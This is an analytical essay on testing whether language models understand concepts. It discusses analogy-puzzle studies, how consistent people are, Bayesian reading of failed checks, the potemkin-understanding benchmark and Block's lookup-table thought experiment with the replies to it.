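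Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 263 people and three models, using puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, partly scrambled versions of it and alphabets of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4 per cent, GPT-3 48.8 and GPT-4 45.2. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet was unfamiliar. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, mainly because people did worse on them too. With one added complication, people scored 35.8 per cent and GPT-4 27.1.

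Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could follow the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97 per cent of the time, so it seemed to have the knowledge the puzzles required but to be unable to use it.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the difficulty was counting. They argued that solving a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, and that language models were known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used without prompting to look up the positions of letters. It then solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46 per cent) followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and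 Mitchell's data. For instance, it might swap the second and fourth letters, as the puzzle's example had done, when the intended rule was to sort the letters.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because a solver can see what follows b without knowing that it is the sixth letter of the new alphabet, and Hofstadter had meant the puzzles not to involve arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but can easily look back at it, so the task may be easier for them. They also warn against dismissing a solution just because people would reach it differently.

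When Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to code to help it count, however, they also let it reason at length, whereas without code they had told it to give only its answer. The improvement is good evidence that something other than a lack of analogical ability was holding the model back, but it does not show that the problem was counting. Lewis and Mitchell's check has a similar limit. It shows that GPT-4 could find one neighbouring letter, but a puzzle requires several such steps, and they too had asked for the answer straight away.

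*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-5.4 at high effort, solved 99.17 per cent of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles when the relevant letters were neighbours and 97.33 per cent when they were two places apart. People in the study by Webb and colleagues had scored 51.5 per cent on the wider gap. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 58.67 and 29.50 per cent on the same two tasks. It was therefore wrong to conclude from GPT-4's errors that language models cannot solve such puzzles. The new scores don't explain why GPT-4 failed, because GPT-5.4 may be better at both counting and analogy. They also come from a single scrambled alphabet, in puzzles that had been public for some time.

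### How consistent people are

Step 3 of the argument holds that a system that understood would not err in this way. We can test this on people, since we credit them with understanding many things, and they are less consistent than the argument requires. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work which found that people who can state the rule for telling odd from even often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who get it right still say that it is "less even" than 400.

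In one experiment, 142 people chose between two endings for short everyday scenes. They averaged 71 per cent, while GPT-5.2 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90. People's answers depended on how the experimenters framed the question. When told that some soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they usually worked out that the soup had been on the table, but when told that it was on the table, they often failed to predict that it would get colder.

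Inattention does not fully explain these errors. The researchers gave a second group of 70 people some of the same questions twice. Accuracy on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and people who had got a question wrong were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong again. Some defended their wrong answers.

The content of a question mattered as well. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than one per cent did. Carelessness cannot explain that result, because people who chose at random would be right half the time. Perhaps nearly everyone assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their scenes are somewhat ambiguous. Where people have a sensible second reading, the rule behind the check is not sound, though a second reading cannot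 explain the even-number errors.

It is more plausible that understanding is compatible with a fair amount of inconsistency than that most people do not understand heat or even numbers. How much inconsistency it is compatible with depends on the check. Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right in all 18 cases when the correct story came first but in only 13 when it came second, whereas people scored 78 per cent in either order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which concerns questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, reports that most models were about as consistent as people across alternate forms of a test. The models' consistency broke down when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options.

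A failed check is much stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding if people who understand the subject almost never fail it than if they often do. Testers can estimate how often such people fail by giving them the same check. The estimate is only a guide for models, which may fail because of formats that people find easy.

### Lapses, misconceptions and guesses

A wrong answer can come from a lapse, in which the system has the right idea and slips. It can come from a misconception, which is a stable wrong idea, or from a guess. Misconceptions and guesses count against understanding, while an occasional lapse hardly does. A few controls help to separate them:

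| Control | After a lapse | With a misconception | With guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Mostly right answers | The same wrong answer | Varying answers |
| Inspect the probabilities of the answers | Most weight on the right one | Most weight on a wrong one | Weight spread evenly |
| Ask new questions on the same point | Few, scattered errors | Errors that fit one wrong rule | Scores near chance |

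*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) describes a simple version of the first control. The researchers asked both people and models every question three times, and counted a question as stable if all three answers were right or all three were wrong.

Answer probabilities can distinguish models that fail in different ways. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues measured the entropy of these probabilities, which for four options runs from 0 (all on one answer) to 1.39 (spread evenly). The three Pythia models averaged between 1.32 and 1.34, so they were guessing. A Qwen model usually gave one answer a probability above 95 per cent but was right only 32.8 per cent of the time, which looks more like a misconception.

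A failed check may also reflect a habit of favouring one answer. When Jiang and Zhai described their queues with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78 per cent of the original questions, although yes was correct for only half of them. A tester who had asked only questions whose correct answer was no might have mistaken this habit for a false belief about left and right.

Average scores can hide lapses. On queues described with "in front of" and "behind", GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 per cent on the original versions and 72.0 per cent on the rewritten ones. But in 32.9 per cent of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong, and the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. Jiang and Zhai also varied one feature at a time to find the cause. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, while turning the statements around as well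 lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points. GPT-4.1 therefore had trouble mainly with the reversed phrases, not with the order of the statements.

### How much a failure or a pass should change our minds

The force of a failure depends on how often systems that understand would fail the same check, and how often other systems would. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model does or does not understand a subject, so that our starting belief is 0.5. Suppose also that systems that understand fail the check 5 per cent of the time, and others 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, our belief that the model understands should fall after a failure to

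(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08

A pass raises the belief to about 0.70, given pass rates of 95 per cent with understanding and 40 per cent without it. A failure changes the belief more than a pass does because it is 12 times as likely without understanding as with it, whereas a pass is only about 2.4 times as likely with understanding as without it.

Now suppose that an awkward format or a limit on reasoning makes systems that understand fail 30 per cent of the time. Systems that do not understand are then only twice as likely to fail, so a failure lowers our belief that a system understands to about 0.33. Changing one setting can shift a real model's failure rate by a similar amount. GPT-5.4's answers about queues of up to 1,024 people disagreed in 20.8 per cent of pairs without reasoning and in 0.6 per cent at high effort.

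Failures are more informative than passes, as is commonly believed, when a check is easy to pass without understanding, but passes are more informative when the test is very hard. Suppose that systems that understand pass such a test 70 per cent of the time, and others only 1 per cent. If we initially put the probability that a system understands at 0.5, a pass raises it to about 0.99. A failure lowers it only to about 0.23, because many systems that understand also fail.

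| Test | Fail rate with understanding | Fail rate without | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary check with an auxiliary factor | 30% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Very hard test | 30% | 99% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The rates are invented, and testers rarely know the real ones. But the calculation shows what two people disagree about when they draw different conclusions from the same failure. Lewis and Mitchell thought that a system with a general grasp of analogy would seldom fail in a scrambled alphabet, while Webb and colleagues thought it would fail often if it could not count.

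Repeated failures are stronger evidence when they have separate causes. If two failures are independent and each is twice as likely without understanding, together they lower the probability that the model understands from 0.5 to 0.2. Ten failures caused by one confusing format provide little more evidence than one, so changing the format is usually more informative than adding questions.

### How far one failure reaches

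By late 2026, AI models were proving major theorems, but models still fail at easy tasks. GPT-5.4 loses track of who is in front of whom in a long enough queue, and even the best models miss some questions in Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of questions that people find easy. Proving a major theorem is a very hard test in the sense of the calculation above, so passing it is strong evidence of some mathematical competence. The failures are also real, but they conflict with the proofs only if both are evidence about a single, general capacity.

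In people, one skill is often a good sign of others. Queloz and Beckmann doubt that this is as true of language models, and Webb and colleagues see no particular reason to expect it of systems that developed so differently from us. If they are right, an error about queues should lower our confidence in what the model says about other queues but hardly affect our view of its number theory. Its number theory proof is also no reason to trust it with queues.

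Jiang and Zhai draw a stricter conclusion within a single subject. They consider a model competent in ordering only if it correctly answers every version of every problem to which the same rule applies, whatever the problem's length. A single failure violates that condition, although they point out that it does not show what went wrong inside the model. The condition is sensible for engineers who need reliable software, but it is too strict as a test of understanding. A person who read 2,047 shuffled statements about a queue would probably make some mistakes too, and we would not conclude that they did not understand "in front of".

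A failure is also specific to the model and setting tested. GPT-4's trouble with scrambled alphabets was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4's performance, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.33 per cent on the puzzles with neighbouring letters at low effort, about ten points below its score at high effort. GPT-4o's unrhymed verse is an equally narrow result. To reach a more general conclusion, Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it, across many concepts.

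## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

A teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands haiku by asking for a definition and an example or two. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. A language model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and it could then answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

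*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the term "potemkin" for a question about a concept that a model gets wrong even though it has correctly answered the questions that would show that a person understood the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

### Keystone sets

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that determine which poems are haiku. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact, not a concept, because it doesn't sort anything. Let X be the set of all strings of text that bear on the concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. Every member of H except f\* is a human misunderstanding.

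A keystone set S is a smallest set of strings for which this holds:

If f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept gets every question in S right. Suppose people misread the rules of haiku in only three ways. Ann thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, Ben accepts any three lines with 17 syllables in total, and Cara accepts any three lines at all. The table shows which of four poems each of them would call a haiku. The last column shows the answers of an imaginary model that accepts any poem that mentions rain and otherwise follows the correct rule. Only the fourth poem mentions rain.

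| Syllables per line | Correct answer | Ann | Ben | Cara | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 6-6-5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4-4-4, about rain | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Ann gets the 5-7-5 poem wrong, and Ben and Cara get the 6-6-5 poem wrong. The two poems form a keystone set because together they reveal all three misunderstandings, and neither is enough alone. The 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems form another. The model gets all three poems right, so it passes either exam, but it does not have the rule, which makes the poem about rain a potemkin.

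Mancoridis and colleagues' main result is that keystone sets are valid tests for models if L, the set of interpretations open to models, is the same as H. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If models only ever made Ann's mistake, L would differ from H, but the exam would still work. An exam fails if and only if at least one misreading open to a model agrees with f\* on every question in S. The framework cannot establish how common such misreadings are, so the researchers measured them.

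The framework also does not allow for lapses, because f gives each string one fixed value. A model that knows the rule but miscounts one poem has, by definition, potemkin understanding. A single function also cannot easily describe a model that contradicts itself, as GPT-4o did when it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then seemed to reject it.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone in their benchmark. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme; 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of what one has already spent); and nine concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves, judging 211 (94.2 per cent) correct.

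The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model said whether an example was an instance of the concept. The literary examples were partly original and partly from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists labelled each one.
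- **Generating.** The model produced an instance under extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it became, or ceased to be, an instance. It might have to complete a haiku with some words missing.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. The published classification rates are double the actual error rates, so the table gives both.

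| Model | Classifying, as published | Classifying, share wrong | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27.0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33.0% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
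| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The main table in the conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the seven rates above it average 0.55, which is also the figure in the paper's appendix.

GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then could not name a length (anything between 5 and 9) that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2.

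Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. When the models had to construct games, Gemini and Qwen failed every time, while Claude failed on two of nine concepts. Claude also wrote acceptable examples of every bias, but it disagreed with the psychologists about 31 per cent of the labels on the Reddit posts. Claude may be able to produce textbook cases without recognising real ones, or it may often be debatable whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism". The paper does not report how often the three psychologists disagreed with one another. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects the results for games.

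A model could also fail the generation task by breaking an extra constraint while getting the concept right. Some prompts set a constraint that seems impossible to satisfy, asking for a symmetric game in which no payoff appeared twice, even across the two players. When the players in a symmetric game swap strategies, their payoffs swap too, so every such game repeats numbers. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers, one for each model, so it hardly changes the overall rate. It would matter more for the game theory results, where each model produced only nine answers.

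### What the doubling does

To correct the classification results for guessing, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so that 1 means no better than chance. If C is the share of correct answers, the published rate is

2 × (1 − C)

The published rate is double the error rate, which equals one minus the chance-corrected score that Mancoridis and Hitzig use, with p set to 1/2. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the published rate estimates how often it doesn't know. Suppose that a model knows the answer for 45 per cent of the examples and guesses on the other 55 per cent. It will get about half of its guesses wrong, for an error rate of about 27.5 per cent, and doubling that gives 55 per cent. A model with a firm misconception like Ann's isn't guessing, so the doubled figure is too high for it.

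Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates in their table. They state in the caption that they scaled these values, and the detailed results confirm that they left the others alone. Gemini's rate for generating games is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which can happen only if every answer was wrong. Its rate for editing the bias examples is 0.09, or one error in 11, which doubling would have made 0.18. The criticism that doubling inflates the results is therefore fair to the extent that readers take the classification rate of 0.55 for a share of wrong answers. But it is a mistake to halve the whole table, which would reduce the rates for generating and editing from 40 to 20 per cent.

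The real error rates are therefore 27.5 per cent for classifying and about 40 per cent for generating and editing. The models were better at recognising instances than at producing them, but the doubling in the published figures makes this hard to see.

### Whether the models contradict themselves

A model may fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, as Ann does, or because its answers follow no single idea. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a generator-evaluator test. Nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, 2,880 items in all. In a separate query, the researchers showed each item to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. Ann would write 5-8-5 poems and accept them as haiku, so she would never contradict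 herself. A model that approved everything would do no better than chance, because it would contradict itself on every non-example, which is half of the items.

The incoherence score is twice the rate of mismatches. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The overall score was 0.22, which means mismatches occurred in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for much of this, with mismatches nearly a third of the time. On game theory, Claude's mismatch rate was 52 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The other seven models averaged 0.11, a mismatch rate of between 5 and 6 per cent.

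Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, although a behavioural test cannot show what a model represents. It is weaker for the other models. Llama-3.3, for example, misclassified 28.5 per cent of the benchmark's examples but contradicted itself on only 9.5 per cent of the examples it wrote. Either most of its benchmark errors had another source, or its own examples were easier to judge.

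### The automated estimate

The benchmark needed experts to write and mark examples. Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that doesn't need experts and works for any subject with existing exam questions. It begins with MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a model answers a question correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error in it. The same model then grades the answers, and any grade other than the intended one counts as a potemkin. The answers with errors are included to catch a model that marks every answer correct.

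The overall rate was 0.62. That figure is doubled too, so the grade differed from the intended one about 31 per cent of the time.

The researchers call this a lower bound. If a model presents an answer as correct and then rejects it, the model has made a mistake in either the answer or the grade. The procedure misses every wrong answer that the model then approves, so the true number of mistakes should be higher than the number found.

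That argument works for one quantity, which is the share of answer-and-grade pairs that contain at least one mistake. It does not work for the rate at which a model gets questions wrong. Suppose that a model errs in 10 per cent of its answers and, independently, in 10 per cent of its grades. The two conflict when exactly one of them is mistaken, which happens in

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent

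of pairs. This is just under the 19 per cent of pairs that contain a mistake, as the argument promises, but it is nearly twice the model's error rate at either task. Doubling then turns it into 0.36. The published 0.62 is likewise not a minimum share of anything, and the minimum that the argument supports is 31 per cent of pairs.

A mistake is also not necessarily a potemkin. With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the opening questions right, so some models will have reached the next stage without passing any keystone. A follow-up question may be ambiguous. People who understand a subject can overlook a subtle error, and the model may have failed to insert one. The grading instructions also required completely correct reasoning, so an answer with an arithmetic slip should have been marked wrong even if the concept was sound.

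In the paper's illustration, Claude answered that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, then rejected that answer. Third cousins is correct, so the model could use the concept but went wrong when checking its answer. Mancoridis and colleagues still count this as a failure, because a judge who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. But it is a different failure from being unable to answer, and the overall rate does not separate the two.

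### Why reasoning helped on one test only

Three of the nine models, marked in the table, reason at length before they answer. Both scores are on the doubled scale.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
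| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The reasoning models averaged 0.08 on incoherence, against 0.30 for the rest, but the two groups averaged almost the same on the automated estimate, at 0.61 and 0.62 respectively. This is odd, because both tests ask a model to judge its own work. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5, although nine models are too few to conclude much from that.

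The most likely explanation is that the incoherence test lets a model choose its own material. A model that thinks before it writes can pick a textbook example of slant rhyme, check it, and recognise it again later. Follow-up questions to an academic exam are harder to keep simple. The automated test may also get harder as the model gets better, because a more capable model can write errors that are harder for it to detect, and one that reasons at length has more chances to find fault with a good answer. Mancoridis and colleagues give one combined rate for good and spoiled answers, so we cannot tell which of these happened.

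Reasoning can also lead a model to drop a correct objection. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition concerned a standby component that takes over when the primary one fails. The false version left out the primary component and mentioned only "a failure". The models without reasoning took the text more literally and flagged the omission. In other cases, a reasoning model noticed the problem, wrote it down and accepted the definition anyway. The 78 cases help explain how reasoning can hurt, but they do not show that it hurts on balance, because they leave out the cases where it helped.

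DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested on the main benchmark, had the lowest rate for classifying and tied with Qwen for the highest rate for editing.

### Is a definition a keystone for people?

The framework rests on a claim about people that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test. They write that "we have faith" that anyone who can clearly define a haiku has understood haiku. Many teachers would not share that faith, because students memorise definitions for exams and then cannot apply them. Some people who can state the rule for even numbers still call 798 odd. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* makes a similar point about exams, which do not always reflect what students can do and favour people who are good at them.

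A defender can reply that the framework doesn't require definitions to be keystones. If some people can define haiku without being able to recognise one, then a definition is not a keystone set, and the tester should pick better questions. This defends the framework but weakens the benchmark, because if the definitions were not keystones, the errors that followed them were not potemkins and don't show that models misunderstand in ways that people cannot. Even without any comparison with people, the benchmark still shows that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it would use the concept correctly.

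Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated that a definition alone might be too weak a test. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify up to four examples correctly, and then measured how often it would answer ten further questions without a mistake. This share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, a gain they call modest. But the share more than doubled, and ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A model that was right 91 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 39 per cent of the time. Adding examples to the test therefore seems to help a good deal, although it does not eliminate the problem.

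The paper also has no measured human baseline, so we do not know how people who gave correct definitions would have done on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard for people, and present mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make. One convincing example is a model that offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. A less convincing example involves the anapest, which is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one. Asked to complete an anapest beginning with "further", a model supplied "than before". That is wrong because it makes five syllables, but "further" is normally stressed on its first syllable, so it is unclear what the right answer would have been.

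Examples picked because they look inhuman cannot show how often people would make the same mistakes. People who can define a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, might well struggle to construct a game whose equilibrium has specified probabilities. Three psychologists labelled each Reddit post, so the researchers could easily get a rough human baseline for those posts by comparing each psychologist's label with the other two. If the psychologists disagreed with each other nearly as often as Claude disagreed with them, the models' errors on those posts would be weak evidence about their grasp of the biases.

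These objections also limit the paper's conclusions about benchmarks. Mancoridis and colleagues write that the high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. But the main experiment tested definitions, and in most exams students have to apply what they know. The automated procedure started from exam questions, but only one at a time. Neither experiment tested whether a model that had passed a whole exam in a subject misused the concepts the exam covered. The researchers accept that a model that scores 95 per cent on a sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on more questions of the same kind. They doubt that the score carries over to other uses of the concept, and their results give good reason to doubt it for these seven models.

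### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The rates may well be lower for newer models, given how far GPT-5.4 surpassed GPT-4 on the letter-string puzzles, but no one seems to have published a replication on them.

The nearest later evidence comes from a different task, in which rival firms choose where to locate in a market. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares how often two small OpenAI models described the correct strategy with how often they carried it out. Across five prompt setups, GPT-4.1-mini described it correctly in 18.5 to 33.3 per cent of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, carried it out in 7.4 to 25.9 per cent of cases. The paper relates the gap to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. It does not replicate the potemkin study,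 because the models in that study nearly always gave correct definitions, whereas these two usually got even the description wrong.

With one of the five prompts, GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy as often as it followed it, in 25.9 per cent of cases, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table lists a gap of 14.8 per cent for that prompt. Both figures can be right if the model described the correct strategy in some cases and followed it in others. Comparing only the two averages would miss this, so any replication should match each definition with the same model's use of the same concept, as Mancoridis and colleagues did.

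## Whether memorised answers could pass

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it may only have memorised the definition. Testers can expose this with follow-up questions, as Mancoridis and colleagues did, but a system with enough memory might have stored the answers to those too. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that has a stored reply to everything.

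### Block's machine

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

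When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. It then looks for conversations that begin with those two lines and the person's next remark, and repeats this until the hour is up. A tidier version stores a tree with one reply to each possible opening remark, one to each possible response to that reply, and so on. Both versions are lookup tables, which pair each possible input with a stored output.

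The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a machine is possible.
2. Whatever anyone typed to it for an hour, it would reply sensibly.
3. It is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He chose the word "capacity" to state his opponents' view in its strongest form. A paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, does not behave intelligently but still has the capacity to.

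Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other's board. His games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. His argument excludes only behaviour produced by finding a stored reply and repeating it. A machine needn't think as we do to be intelligent, and Block would still call friendly Martians intelligent if their mental machinery turned out to be quite different from ours.

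The same reasoning applies to understanding. A tester could expose LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, by asking about a time it did not contain, but Block's table has no missing entries. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt look for success on new cases, but no case they could try within the hour would be new to Block's table.

### Why the table would pass every consistency check

Take any system f whose answers pass a set of consistency checks. For every possible conversation h that fits into an hour, store the reply that f would give, so that the table T satisfies

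T(h) = f(h)

Since T gives the same answers as f, it passes every check that f passes.

The programmers could also manage this without copying another system. If a tester asks how likely Argentina is to win the World Cup and then how likely it is to survive the group stage, the programmers could make sure that the second answer was no lower, because they wrote it for a branch of the tree that already contained the first. A generator-evaluator test is no harder, because the machine's verse is already on the branch when the tester asks whether it rhymes, and the programmers can store the correct verdict there. To pass checks that spread related questions over separate conversations, they would have to give Aunt Bertha the same opinions on every branch, which is more work but possible.

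Repeating a question would not help either, because a tree with one reply at each point always repeats itself exactly. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that this repetition might reveal the table if judges compared notes. But any program that makes no random choices would repeat itself too, however intelligent it was. He also notes that the table would have to store pauses. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would look suspicious.

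### Objections to the argument

The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1,500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott's estimate is larger still. He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, mostly in common words, and gets about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. Fifty turns then require more than 10^18,000 entries. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, a slip that makes no difference to the point.)

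Block answers that a logically possible counterexample is enough, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every logically possible case, including those that could never arise in practice. This answer works against anyone who defines intelligence or understanding as a capacity for certain behaviour. It does not refute the more modest view that sensible behaviour is strong evidence of understanding, because evidence can be strong even when we can imagine cases where it would be misleading.

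Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. His argument requires some difference between what the machine says and what an intelligent person would say. One possible difference is that a table recorded last year contains no opinions about this morning's news. Block replies that a castaway would have none either, and we would still think him intelligent.

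Another possible difference between the machine and a person is that only the person can carry on talking when the hour ends. Block replies that people die, so no person can talk for ever, and that the programmers could always prepare a longer table. That is true, but a long enough conversation would expose any particular table. The machine and a person therefore differ in behaviour, though only a tester with more time than the programmers had allowed for would see it.

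McDermott instead questions whether the machine is unintelligent. He starts with an actor who types answers as Aunt Bertha. Nobody would credit the machine with those answers, because the judge is really talking to the actor. He then supposes that a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every message the judge might send next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually they would have recorded the whole table before the test began. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he disqualifies any table made this way.

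McDermott then describes a table that needs no actors. Suppose a program can model a person's thinking, leaving conscious experience aside, well enough to hold a conversation. The program runs in a loop, in which it reads a message, works out a reply and updates its memory. A compiler, the software that translates programs into machine code, often speeds up a loop by "unrolling" it, or writing out the repeated steps one after another. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the loop can repeat only a limited number of times. The compiler could therefore unroll it completely and keep simplifying until only an enormous set of if-then statements remained, one for each entry in the table. The program's behaviour never changes during this process, and McDermott can find no step at which its intelligence would vanish. He argues that if the original program was intelligent, we cannot simply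 assume that the table is not.

Both of McDermott's arguments rely on the lack of a sharp line, but small steps can add up to a real difference even without one. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time still ends up bald. The two arguments are also in tension. Something has to work out a reply to every message the judge might send before the table can contain those replies. That looks very much like running the program in advance. If so, the table plays back the program's thinking, as it played back the actors'.

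McDermott shows that "it only looks things up" is an incomplete description of the machine, because it leaves out where the entries came from. But Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that Block's machine would not be intelligent, and McDermott concedes that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it.

### Shieber's reply

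The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but asks whether a tester who has watched a system pass should take that possibility seriously. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argues that a pass can be as good as a proof if we tolerate a tiny chance of error and make a weak assumption about physics. He had summarised the argument in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006).

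An interactive proof is a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose a man claims that two huge networks differ in structure, and a woman has no practical way to check. She secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which one she picked. If the networks differ, he can always tell. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. She never gets a conventional proof, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

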